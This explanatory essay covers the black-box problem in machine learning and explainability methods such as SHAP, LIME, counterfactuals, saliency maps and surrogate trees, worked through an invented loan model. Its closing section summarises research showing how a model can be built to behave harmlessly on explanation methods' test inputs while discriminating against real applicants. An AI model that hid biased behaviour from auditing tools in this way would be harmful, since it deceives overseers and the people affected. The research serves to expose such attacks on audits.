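# The Black-Box Problem in Machine Learning and the Rules on Explaining AI Decisions in the US, India and the EU

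## Why are machine-learning systems called black boxes?

In machine learning, a black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can see, but they cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. Some systems are black boxes because their owners keep them secret, some because the calculation is too large or complex for anyone to understand, and many for both reasons. Machine learning is a way of making software in which a computer works out a formula from records of past cases, instead of a programmer writing the rules. Banks use such formulas to decide on loans, employers to sort job applications, courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and hospitals to support diagnoses. The results sometimes baffle even the developers, as Pavlidis notes in *Unlocking the Black Box* (2024). The European Union, the United States and India have all responded with rules or official principles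 on explaining what these systems do.

The phrase comes from engineering, where it meant a component that an engineer could describe by its inputs and outputs without looking inside. The philosopher Mario Bunge developed the idea into a general theory in 1963. By 2001 bank supervisors were using the phrase as a criticism. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, warned that a "black box" that a bank's own staff did not understand well gave no confidence in its credit ratings, according to *Managing explanations* (2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper by Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues.

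The legal scholar Frank Pasquale brought the phrase into political debate with *The Black Box Society* (2015), a book about search engines, finance and the trade in personal reputations. He used both meanings of "black box", a recorder that logs everything and a device nobody can see into, to describe companies that collect detailed data on people's lives while hiding their own methods. Much of this secrecy was deliberate, and even a very simple formula would count as a black box if a company kept it secret. Machine learning adds a difficulty that remains even after a company discloses its method.

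### Three ways to score a borrower

A lender may want to estimate how likely an applicant is to default, that is, to stop repaying. The facts used in the calculation, such as income, debts and late payments, are called features. The model is a formula that turns features into a score, and the adjustable numbers in the formula are its parameters. Training adjusts the parameters until the scores fit the lender's records of past loans, which show who repaid. Prediction applies the trained formula to a new applicant's features. To make a decision, the lender then compares the score with a cut-off. The *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2007) from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many US banks, describes how each bank sets its own cut-off based on how much risk it will accept. The same score can therefore lead to approval at one bank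 and refusal at another.

A scoring system can be as simple as a form that a loan officer fills in by hand, according to the FDIC's *Fair Lending Implications* (2005). Suppose the form gives 45 points for two years without a late payment, 25 for debts below a third of income and 15 for five years in the same job, and the lender requires 60 to approve a loan. An applicant with low debts and a steady job but a recent late payment gets 40, and anyone can see that the late payment is the reason for the rejection. Real scorecards have more lines, and their points often come from logistic regression, a statistical method that adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. FICO, the company behind the best-known US credit scores, chose logistic regression partly because people can interpret it, as Lipton reports in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). But people can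 follow the calculation without understanding the real-world relationships behind it. Lipton points out that the weight on vaccination in a model of flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the features also include old age or weak immunity.

The next step up in complexity is an ensemble of decision trees. A single tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions (are debts above 40% of income? any late payment this year?) that ends in a number. In a boosted ensemble, software builds trees one after another, fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their numbers. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) used a model of this type, with roughly 87 features, as its black-box benchmark on loans from the online lender Lending Club.

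In a model with 500 such trees, each four questions deep, one applicant's score depends on 2,000 answers and is the sum of 500 small numbers. Each question is readable and each step is simple, but a person can't follow how they add up. Late payments may come up in 200 of the trees, with different thresholds and after different earlier questions, so no single number in the model shows how much a late payment affects the score. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) makes the same point about very large sets of simple rules, which nobody can work through in their head. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research that puts the limit at about seven rules, which a reader of this model would reach before the end of the second tree.

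A neural network consists of layers of small computing units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, and passes on the total after a simple adjustment, such as replacing a negative total with zero. The first layer receives the applicant's features, and the last produces the probability of default. A modest network with 87 features and two inner layers of 100 units each has about 19,000 parameters. Training repeatedly adjusts all of them slightly to reduce the error on past loans.

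In a neural network, the reasoning becomes impossible to follow at the first layer. Each question in a decision tree concerns something identifiable, but the number that leaves a unit in the network mixes income, debts, job history and everything else in proportions that nobody chose and no word describes. The next layer then combines these mixtures. Pavlidis counts this lack of any match between the network's internal quantities and features that people would recognise among the main causes of opacity, along with the number of layers and the non-linearity. Non-linearity, a small adjustment inside each unit, makes the effect of one more late payment depend on all the applicant's other features. Without it, the whole network would reduce to one weighted sum, about as readable as a long scorecard.

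How easy a model is to understand depends on its size as much as its type. Lipton argues that a linear model with enough features, or a deep enough decision tree, can be harder to understand than a compact neural network. Researchers who want readable trees therefore keep them shallow, as *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) does in its comparison of interpretable models.

### What publishing the code would cure

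In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), Jenna Burrell, a sociologist then at the University of California, Berkeley, described three causes of opacity. Companies and governments keep some systems secret on purpose. Most people cannot read code, so they would not understand a program even if it were published. And machine-learning models operate at a scale, and in a mathematical form, that do not match the way people reason, so even experts cannot follow them. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, by the computer scientist Rudin (2018), defines a black box more narrowly, as a model that is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or proprietary. Burrell's inclusion of technical literacy matters for someone refused a loan, who may be unable to read a model that any statistician could.

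The software that trains a tree ensemble is often already free to download. A lender keeps secret the finished trees that training produces, the choice of features and the data, so disclosure would have to cover these to end the secrecy. Secrecy can also keep a lender from understanding a model it gets from another firm. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that in a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, half of the respondents only partly understood the AI they used because it came from other firms.

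Owners have reasons to keep their models secret. Rudin observes that a company that charges for each prediction could lose its profits if a simple, open model replaced its own. A better reason is that people who know how a model works may game it. Lipton gives the example of borrowers who improve their debt ratio by requesting higher credit limits while keeping their spending the same, which doesn't make them more likely to repay.

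Disclosing a system's code does not directly help an applicant who cannot read it, so even a three-line scorecard can be a black box to that person. Disclosure does let a journalist, a consumer group or a hired expert read the code on the applicant's behalf. It does very little about opacity that comes from a model's scale and form. Anyone can download the parameters of some large language models, the systems behind chatbots, but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that predicting how those models will behave remains difficult. A large neural network is therefore still a black box to the engineers who trained it, even when all its weights are public.

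### Why opacity became a public concern

People ask for explanations, Lipton argues, when the quantity that training optimises differs from what they care about. If trusting a model only meant being confident that it predicts well, a sufficiently accurate model would deserve trust and an explanation would serve no purpose. The standard example comes from medicine. Researchers trained a model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and it gave patients who also had asthma a lower risk. This matched the records, because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively and more of them had lived. A hospital that used the scores to decide who needed urgent care would have taken away the treatment that had helped them survive. Testing the model's accuracy on the same records would not have revealed the danger.

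An employer wants to hire productive staff and to give candidates the fair and lawful process it owes them. It can measure productivity, but Lipton points out that ethics and legality are hard to express as a number for training to maximise.

Errors in individual cases are a further problem in credit and criminal justice. Rudin cites people wrongly denied parole, and calculates that if clerks mistype 1% of the roughly 130 entries behind COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use, more than half of all forms will contain a mistake. Someone who cannot see how the entries produce the score has little chance of showing that a mistake mattered. By 2019 the concern had reached governments and companies generally. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) reports that 73 of 84 prominent AI strategy documents surveyed that year mentioned transparency or explainability.

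### Interpretable, explainable, faithful

An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow its whole calculation. Lipton asks whether someone with the inputs and parameters could work through every step in a reasonable time, though he concedes that "reasonable" is subjective. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey of the field, distinguishes models that a person can think through as a whole from less open models whose parts each make sense on their own. The 500-tree ensemble is of the second kind, because a person can read each tree but can't follow how all 500 work together.

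Explainability is the broader ability to give a person an understandable account of an output, by whatever means. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues write that every interpretable model is explainable, but not the reverse. The same is true of people. A manager can give reasons for hiring someone, although nobody can trace what went on in the manager's brain. For a black-box model, the account usually has to come from a separate method applied after the model is built. Researchers call this a "post-hoc", or after-the-fact, explanation.

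Writers disagree on what "interpretability" and "explainability" mean, and the two words are likely to be swapped in laws and guidance. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat them as synonyms. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use interpretability for how a model reached an output and explainability for why, and mention that the US standards agency NIST has defined them the other way round. In 2026, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* still called interpretability an ill-defined concept.

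Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation describes how a model behaves overall, and a local explanation accounts for one decision. A scorecard supplies both, because the table of points is the global explanation and the applicant's completed form is the local one. With an ensemble or a neural network, one may be available without the other. For example, a lender may know that debt is the most influential feature across all its customers and still be unable to tell a particular customer whether debt contributed to the refusal.

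An explanation can be faithful, plausible, both or neither. Jacovi and Goldberg define a faithful explanation as one that accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and a plausible one as one that convinces people. Most people would believe a lender who told an applicant that recent late payments caused a refusal. If the score actually depended on the applicant's postcode, that explanation would be plausible but unfaithful, and the applicant might pay every bill on time for a year to no effect. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind in court, where a judge takes it for the model's actual reasoning. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) describes a similar risk in medicine, where a doctor accepts an explanation without checking it and chooses the wrong treatment.

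Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot tell from reading an explanation whether it is faithful, meaning that it shows how the model reached its answer, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. An unfaithful explanation can still help people do their jobs. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words in a text when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) add in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a NIST report, that the accuracy of an explanation is separate from the accuracy of the decision, so a system can give a false reason for a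 correct refusal.

Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Rudin argues that an explanation that matched a black box perfectly would make the black box unnecessary, and that any simpler explanation leaves something out. Rudin concludes that important decisions should not rest on black boxes. Jacovi and Goldberg also regard perfect faithfulness as out of reach, but they want researchers to establish how much faithfulness is enough for a given use.

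### Who wants an explanation

How much explanation is enough depends on who is asking. A person affected by a decision wants to know whether the facts were right, whether there are grounds to object, and what to do differently next time. A full technical account would be useless to most applicants, and a single sentence might be enough. But Lipton sets a stricter standard for contesting a decision. The explanation must make claims that someone could prove false, and there must be a way to change the outcome if they are false.

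The user of the system, such as a loan officer, a judge or a doctor, needs to know when to rely on a score and when to overrule it, which depends partly on what the score leaves out. In Rudin's example, a judge must combine a risk score with the seriousness of the present charge, and can do so sensibly only if they know whether the score already includes that seriousness.

An auditor examines a system from outside and needs a global explanation, with enough access to the model, its data and its documentation to test it on many cases. A regulator checks whether the system meets the applicable requirements, which may call for evidence about the organisation as well as the model. Developers look for faults in the model or its training data, and can use detail that would overwhelm everyone else. Phillips and colleagues write that a detailed explanation can be accurate but useless to its audience,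 while a brief one is easy to grasp but incomplete.

Machine-learning engineers have often designed explanation methods for their own use, according to *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability*. The paper describes a risk to accountability when only engineers use them. The developer then produces the evidence about a system, judges that evidence and decides what, if anything, to change.

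## How do the common explanation methods work?

Most explanation methods alter the facts of a case and record how the model's output changes. Few of these methods are widely used. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) reviewed 30 surveys covering more than 100 methods and found that about 82% of the methods appear in fewer than five surveys. LIME, SHAP, counterfactual explanations and surrogate trees are among the exceptions. Saliency maps serve a similar purpose for neural networks that classify images.

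### An invented loan model

A small invented model lets a reader follow these methods on the same numbers. It scores loan applicants on three yes-or-no features: a missed payment, high debt and a short credit history. An applicant with none of these problems scores 80, and the lender approves anyone who scores at least 60. A missed payment alone lowers the score by 15, high debt by 10 and a short history by 5. A missed payment together with high debt costs a further 10. As a formula:

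score = 80 − 15M − 10D − 5H − 10MD

M, D and H stand for the missed payment, the debt and the history. Each is 1 if the applicant has the problem and 0 if not, so there are eight possible kinds of applicant.

| Problems | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | Approve |
| Missed payment | 65 | Approve |
| High debt | 70 | Approve |
| Short history | 75 | Approve |
| Missed payment, high debt | 45 | Refuse |
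| Missed payment, short history | 60 | Approve |
| High debt, short history | 65 | Approve |
| All three | 40 | Refuse |

The applicant who wants an explanation has all three problems, scores 40 and is refused. The reference case is an applicant with no problems, which leaves a gap of 40 points to explain. The three separate penalties account for 30 of them. The other 10 come from the missed payment and the debt occurring together, and the formula doesn't assign them to either one. Much of the difference between the methods is in how they treat those 10 points.

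This formula is short enough to understand without an explanation method. The methods below use only the scores in the table, as they would with a black box, so readers can check the results against the formula.

### Shapley values and SHAP

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide winnings among players who earn more together than apart. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) later described a player's share as their "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". With a credit score, the features are the players and the gap between the two applicants' scores is the amount to divide.

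The calculation starts with the reference applicant and swaps in the refused applicant's features one at a time, recording how much the score changes at each step. These changes depend on the order of the swaps. A missed payment lowers the score by 15 points if it comes before the debt and by 25 if it comes after, because the extra 10-point drop applies only once both are present. Shapley's method averages each feature's effect over every possible order.

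| Order of adding | Missed payment | High debt | Short history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment, debt, history | −15 | −20 | −5 |
| Payment, history, debt | −15 | −20 | −5 |
| Debt, payment, history | −25 | −10 | −5 |
| Debt, history, payment | −25 | −10 | −5 |
| History, payment, debt | −15 | −20 | −5 |
| History, debt, payment | −25 | −10 | −5 |
| Average | −20 | −15 | −5 |

The averages add up to −40, which is the whole gap. The missed payment and the debt each get half of the 10 points they cause together.

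The usual formula gives the same result without listing the orders:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the share of feature i, n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of the other features, including the empty set. v(S) is the score when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference values. The first bracket is the weight of S, which is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. For the missed payment, the empty set has a weight of 1/3 and a change in score of −15. Debt alone has 1/6 and −25, history alone has 1/6 and −15, and the two together have 1/3 and −25. Multiplying each weight by its change and adding the results gives −20.

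*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the method that made Shapley values a common tool in machine learning. Lundberg and Lee pointed out that six existing methods all produce a starting value plus one number per feature. They proved that, among explanations of this form, only Shapley values have all three of these properties. The starting value and the feature numbers add up to the model's output. A feature missing from the case gets zero. If the model changes so that a feature matters at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its number does not fall.

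Lundberg and Lee also asked people to divide up the credit for a score. In one test, a patient's sickness score was 5 with only a fever or only a cough, 2 with both and 0 with neither. For a patient with both, the Shapley value of each symptom is 1, the average of +5 when it is added first and −3 when it is added second. People's answers agreed with SHAP much more closely than with the rival methods. This is evidence that Shapley's division seems fair to people, but not that it helps them understand a model.

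### What counts as a missing feature

The proof that Shapley values are unique doesn't specify what score to use when a feature is "absent". Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) found in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that different choices give very different results, which they think makes the uniqueness claim meaningless. The loan example uses the variant they call Baseline Shapley, in which an absent feature takes its value from a single reference case.

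Changing the reference case changes the explanation. Suppose the lender compares the refused applicant with someone who also has high debt but was approved with a score of 70. The gap is now 30 points. The missed payment gets −25, the short history −5 and the debt 0, since the two applicants do not differ in debt. Both explanations are correct, but an applicant who saw only the second would not learn that debt contributed to the refusal. No reference case is neutral. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) shows that a reference case made of zeros can give odd results, because zero often has no particular meaning. If the reference is an average person, a feature on which the applicant is also average gets no share of the gap.

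SHAP software usually compares the applicant with many reference cases and averages the results. It fills in absent features from these cases without regard to the features it has kept, so it may run the model on combinations that hardly exist, such as a 20-year-old with 25 years of credit history. The "conditional" variant avoids this by averaging only over people who share the kept features, but it also spreads credit among features that tend to occur together. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* gives an example in which a feature the model never uses gets as much credit as one it does use. A lender using this variant could therefore tell an applicant that the refusal was partly due to a fact the model did not use.

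The lender must also choose whether to explain the score or the decision. Suppose approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0. In the table of eight applicants, the lender refuses only those with both a missed payment and high debt. The same averaging over six orders then attributes half of the refusal to the missed payment, half to the high debt and none to the short history. The short history lowered the score by 5 points, but the applicant would have been refused without it.

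### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". The idea is that a model may be far too complicated to describe as a whole and still behave simply around one case. LIME works in four steps:

1. It makes altered copies of the case, with some features changed at random.
2. It runs each copy through the model and records the score.
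3. It gives each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original case.
4. It fits a weighted sum of a few features to these scores, in which errors on the heavily weighted copies count most. The coefficients are the explanation.

The smallest possible version of LIME for the loan would use the refused applicant and the three neighbours who each differ by one feature. The applicant scores 40. The score is 65 without the missed payment, 60 without the debt and 45 with a longer history. A linear formula with a constant and three coefficients fits these four scores exactly. The coefficients are −25 for the missed payment, −20 for the debt and −5 for the short history.

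These coefficients add up to −50, but the gap is 40. Removing either the missed payment or the debt also removes the 10 points deducted for having both, so the fitted formula counts those points twice. It would give the reference applicant 90 instead of 80. The formula is still exactly right near the refused applicant, because each coefficient is the number of points this person would gain by fixing that one problem.

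The result depends on how quickly the weights fall with distance, which the person running LIME decides. If LIME used all eight applicants and each changed feature divided an applicant's weight by four, the coefficients would be −23, −18 and −5. With equal weights, they would be −20, −15 and −5, the same as the Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's procedure always produces Shapley values if it uses a particular set of weights and its formula has to match the model exactly for both the applicant and the reference case. They called this version Kernel SHAP.

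LIME removes words from text and greys out patches of similar pixels in images. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on a model that classified online posts as being about Christianity or atheism. The model was right on 94% of the test posts, but LIME showed that the model relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism.

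In another test, they deliberately trained a bad model to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photos in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. After seeing ten of its predictions, 10 of 27 graduate students trusted the model. After the students had also seen the patches LIME highlighted, only 3 did, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. This was an easy test, because the students had all taken a machine-learning course and the fault was conspicuous.

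LIME can only describe a model in terms of the pieces it changes. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photos as "retro", which no selection of image patches could explain. If the model is highly non-linear even close to the case being explained, no linear formula will fit it well. However, LIME can measure how well its formula fits the altered copies, and a user can ask to see that figure.

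### Counterfactual explanations

SHAP and LIME give each feature a number. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), written with EU data protection law in mind, gives the example of an applicant who was refused a loan because their income was £30,000 and would have got it if their income had been £45,000. The applicant can use this information without knowing anything about the model.

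The method searches for the smallest change that gives the desired result. In the loan model, removing the missed payment raises the score to 65 and removing the high debt raises it to 60, so either change is enough for approval. A longer credit history raises it only to 45, which is not enough. There are therefore two smallest counterfactuals, and neither includes the credit history.

For a model with many features, Wachter and colleagues turn the search into a formula. A computer looks for an altered applicant x′ that makes the following total as small as possible:

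λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first part is the squared difference between the new score f(x′) and the target score y′. The second is the distance d between the original applicant x and the altered one. The computer raises the number λ step by step until the new score is close enough to the target. For a lender with a cut-off, the first part should count only shortfalls. Otherwise, if the target is 60, the formula penalises a score of 65, although 65 also wins approval.

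The search also needs a way to compare changes in different features, such as £5,000 of income and one late payment. Wachter and colleagues divide each change by how far people typically are from that feature's median, and add up the results. If people are typically £8,000 from the median income and one late payment from the median number, an £8,000 change in income counts as much as a change of one late payment. This measure tends to produce explanations that involve only a few features, which makes them easier to communicate. It can't be calculated for a yes-or-no feature that fewer than half of applicants have, because the typical difference is zero and the change can't be divided by it.

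Wachter and colleagues used a small neural network to show how much the distance measure matters. The network predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores, and they searched for the changes that would give each student an average prediction. Their first distance measure did not account for the different scales of grades and exam scores. It produced students with a race of 0.3, although only 0 and 1 were meaningful values. When they restricted race to those two values, it produced grade averages of 8.4 and −1.6. Adjusting for the scales made the grades sensible again.

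For Black students, the search repeatedly returned counterfactuals that changed their race to white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant. Similarly, the loan applicant's two counterfactuals leave out credit history, even though it lowered the applicant's score by 5 points.

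The smallest change is not always the most useful one to report. An applicant can pay off debt, but can only wait for a missed payment to stop counting. If a lender mentions only the missed payment, its explanation is true but omits the one thing the applicant could do. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend giving several different counterfactuals and considering which facts a person can change. DiCE, a widely used program, searches for a varied set of counterfactuals in a single run. Sovrano and colleagues note that its results still depend on the distance measure and on assumptions about which features can change independently. For example, someone who takes a better-paid job at another company also goes back to zero years with their employer.

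### Saliency maps

A saliency map shows which pixels of an image the model's output is most sensitive to. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) presented such maps for a network that sorts photos into 1,000 classes. During training, a computer works backwards through the network to calculate how a tiny change in each parameter would affect the error. Simonyan and colleagues kept the parameters fixed and used the same calculation to find how a tiny change in each pixel would affect the score for a class such as "dog". Pixels with a larger effect appear brighter on the map, so the bright areas tend to lie on the dog.

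Simonyan and colleagues entered their saliency maps in a 2013 competition to test how well the maps located objects. The maps missed the object in 46.4% of the test images, compared with 29.9% for the winning entry. However, the winner had trained on images with the objects' positions marked, while Simonyan and colleagues' network had learned only from class labels.

A saliency map measures sensitivity to small changes, which can differ from importance. Suppose a lender's neural network treats five late payments and six alike. For an applicant with five, one more would not change the score, so the measured sensitivity is zero even if late payments are the reason for the refusal. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such methods, describes several remedies. Integrated Gradients averages the sensitivity over a series of steps from a reference case to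 the actual one, and its results add up to the difference between the two cases' scores. Applied to the loan formula, it again gives −20, −15 and −5. Grad-CAM measures sensitivity in one of the network's last layers instead of at the pixels, and produces a coarse heat map of image regions.

Occlusion, which is even simpler, covers one patch of the image at a time and records how much the score drops. Applied to the loan, it removes one problem at a time, which gives 25, 20 and 5, the same sizes as the LIME coefficients from the three neighbours.

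### Surrogate trees

The methods so far explain one decision at a time. A surrogate model is a simple model that imitates a black box as a whole, so it provides a global explanation. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) introduced an early version called TREPAN, which queries a neural network and builds a decision tree from its outputs. The tree learns from the network's predictions rather than from actual outcomes because its purpose is to copy the network, including its mistakes. *Concept Tree* (2019) describes the usual arrangement, in which the black box still makes the decisions and the tree explains them.

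For the loan model, a tree with two questions is enough. It approves applicants with no missed payment, and approves those with one unless their debt is also high. This matches the lender's decision for all eight kinds of applicant, but the tree doesn't show their scores.

The tree's fidelity is the share of cases in which it agrees with the black box. A high fidelity can be misleading about applicants who are refused. If the loan model approves 95% of applicants, a tree that approves everyone has a fidelity of 95% but disagrees with the model on every refusal. A lender should therefore measure fidelity separately among refused applicants.

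A tree with many questions also runs short of real cases to learn from, because each question splits them into smaller groups. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, deal with this by generating artificial cases and running them through the black box. They applied the method to a model that predicts diabetes risk, and the tree pointed to a problem of cause and effect, which a physician confirmed. *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (2017), a related paper, measures agreement with the black box on cases set aside for testing, so that a tree cannot score well by memorising the cases it learned from.

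### What the methods need and what they cost

Some methods need only queries, which means submitting made-up cases to the model and reading the results. A bank can use these methods on a vendor's model even if the vendor keeps the formula secret, and so can an auditor with permission to run cases. Other methods need access to the model's parameters.

| Method | Access to the model | Computing cost |
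|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | Queries | Doubles with each added feature |
| Kernel SHAP | Queries | As many queries as the user can afford; approximate |
| Tree SHAP | The trees themselves | Low, and exact |
| LIME | Queries | Usually thousands of queries per case |
| Counterfactuals | Queries; parameters speed up the search for neural networks | One search per case, repeated from several starting points |
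| Saliency map | All the network's parameters | One pass forwards and one backwards |
| Surrogate tree | Queries and a set of typical cases | Many queries once, then almost nothing per case |

The computation needed for exact Shapley values grows fastest as features are added. A model with three features needs eight scores, while one with 87, the number in the Lending Club benchmark, would need 2⁸⁷, or more than 150 trillion trillion. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features. Beyond that, software can estimate the values by averaging over a random sample of feature orders, but halving the typical error takes four times as many samples.

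*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) introduced Tree SHAP, a shortcut for tree ensembles. It tracks how many of the possible feature sets lead to each end point of a tree, instead of trying the sets one by one. The number of steps is roughly proportional to the number of trees, multiplied by the end points per tree and the square of the depth. For 500 trees with a depth of four and 16 end points each, that is about 128,000 steps, which a laptop finishes in well under a second. *TreeGrad-Ranker* (2026) describes a 2022 algorithm whose steps grow in proportion to the depth instead of its square, which would reduce the total to about 32,000.

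Neural networks have no such shortcut. In *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) proved that computing exact Shapley values for them is NP-hard even in very simple settings, so no known algorithm stays efficient as the number of features grows. For tree ensembles, they found that the calculation is feasible when the trees' numbers add up to a score, but NP-hard when the trees vote on a class such as "approve" or "refuse". A lender with a large ensemble may therefore be able to give an exact breakdown of an applicant's score but only an estimated one of the decision itself.

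LIME's running time depends mainly on how long the model takes to produce a prediction. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees, using 5,000 altered copies of the input, and about ten minutes to explain one from a large image network. A saliency map for the same network would have taken one forward and one backward pass, but making it would have required access to the network's parameters.

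## Are these explanations accurate and useful?

A lender can calculate Shapley values exactly and still give an applicant a misleading explanation. The numbers depend on whom the lender compares the applicant with, and another method may give a different explanation of the same decision. Even a faithful explanation may not tell the applicant what to do next, or whether the refusal was a mistake.

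### The choice of reference case

In the invented loan model, the Shapley values for the missed payment, debt and history were −20, −15 and −5 when the reference case had no problems. When the reference case had high debt, they were −25, 0 and −5. The explanation no longer attributed any of the result to debt, although the model was the same.

The same thing happens with more realistic data. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated credit records and scored them with a boosted tree ensemble. One rejected applicant had a recent, seriously overdue payment and was using 53% of their revolving credit, such as card limits. When they compared this applicant with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed, the overdue payment accounted for the largest part of the gap in scores. They then compared the applicant with passing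 applicants who had more similar payment histories and used 27% of their credit on average. This time, credit use was the largest factor. A lender could truthfully give either as the main reason, although the first suggests waiting and the second suggests paying down a card.

Sometimes the purpose of an explanation determines which reference case to use. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) uses a member of the advantaged group, because an auditor wants to know whether such a person would have got a different score. Suppose a hiring model deducts 10 points from women, and half the candidates are women. Compared with a man, a woman loses 10 points for her sex. Compared with the average candidate, she loses only 5 and a man gains 5, which makes the penalty look half as large. When the explanation is for a refused borrower, its purpose allows several reference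 cases.

### Methods that disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial firms who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all accepted that different methods produce different numbers, but they worried when the methods named different top features, ranked them differently, or disagreed about whether a feature had helped or hurt. One had seen two explanations that disagreed about whether a bankruptcy counted for or against refusing a loan.

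Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP, on four datasets. For a neural network trained on seven features of criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for some defendants. On news articles, most pairs placed fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP ranked the same patches almost identically, with a correlation of 0.90, where 1 means the same order. But the rankings from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which rank single pixels, were practically unrelated, with a correlation of 0.001.

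In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners and researchers pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

LIME and Shapley values can disagree without either being faulty, because they measure different things. In the loan example, the LIME coefficients from the three neighbours show what the applicant would gain by fixing one problem, while Shapley values divide up the gap between the applicant's score and a baseline score. Sarpong and Commey argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two conflicting methods is correct, because each follows from its own assumptions. This is a fair defence when the reader is an expert who knows those assumptions. But an applicant gets one list of reasons and has no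 way of knowing that another method would have produced a different list.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposed training models so that explanation methods agree more often. This would spare users some confusion, but two methods that agree can both be wrong.

### Instability and manipulation

LIME can give two different explanations of the same decision because it alters its copies of the case at random. In the loan example, the refused applicant and the three neighbours gave coefficients of −25, −20 and −5. If LIME had instead drawn the four applicants with at most one problem, the coefficients would have been −15, −10 and −5. Using thousands of copies removes most of this variation.

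Sovrano and colleagues rated ten methods from 1 to 5 for stability, meaning that similar cases get similar explanations. SHAP got a 4, while LIME and the counterfactual program DiCE each got a 1. The ratings are the researchers' judgements from the literature, not new measurements. The researchers started from ChatGPT's estimates and changed every one.

Useful explanations cannot be completely stable. Suppose a lender refuses loans with terms between four and six years. The nearest acceptable term is shorter for a borrower who asked for 59 months and longer for one who asked for 61, so these nearly identical applicants need opposite advice. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven proved in 2022 that explanation methods whose output changes only gradually can give bad advice around such points, according to *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022).

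A dishonest developer could also build a model to fool the explanation. LIME and SHAP test a model on artificial cases, which often look unlike any real person. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that a model can behave harmlessly on these cases while discriminating against real people. They started with models that used only race or gender to make predictions about reoffending, violent crime and credit. After the manipulation, LIME named a harmless feature as the most important in 91% to 100% of test cases, depending on the dataset. SHAP was harder to fool. The discriminatory feature no longer ranked as most important in 84% to 100% of cases under the simplest version of the attack, but in only about 70% under a second version. Hiding the bias from SHAP also changed 9% to 25% of the model's decisions about real cases.

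These results are several years old, and *SHLIME* (2025) has since proposed a defence against such attacks. But Popoola and Sheppard (2026) argue in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that no after-the-fact explanation method can certify that a model reasons fairly. An explanation that doesn't mention race is therefore poor evidence that the model ignores race, at least when the lender has something to hide.

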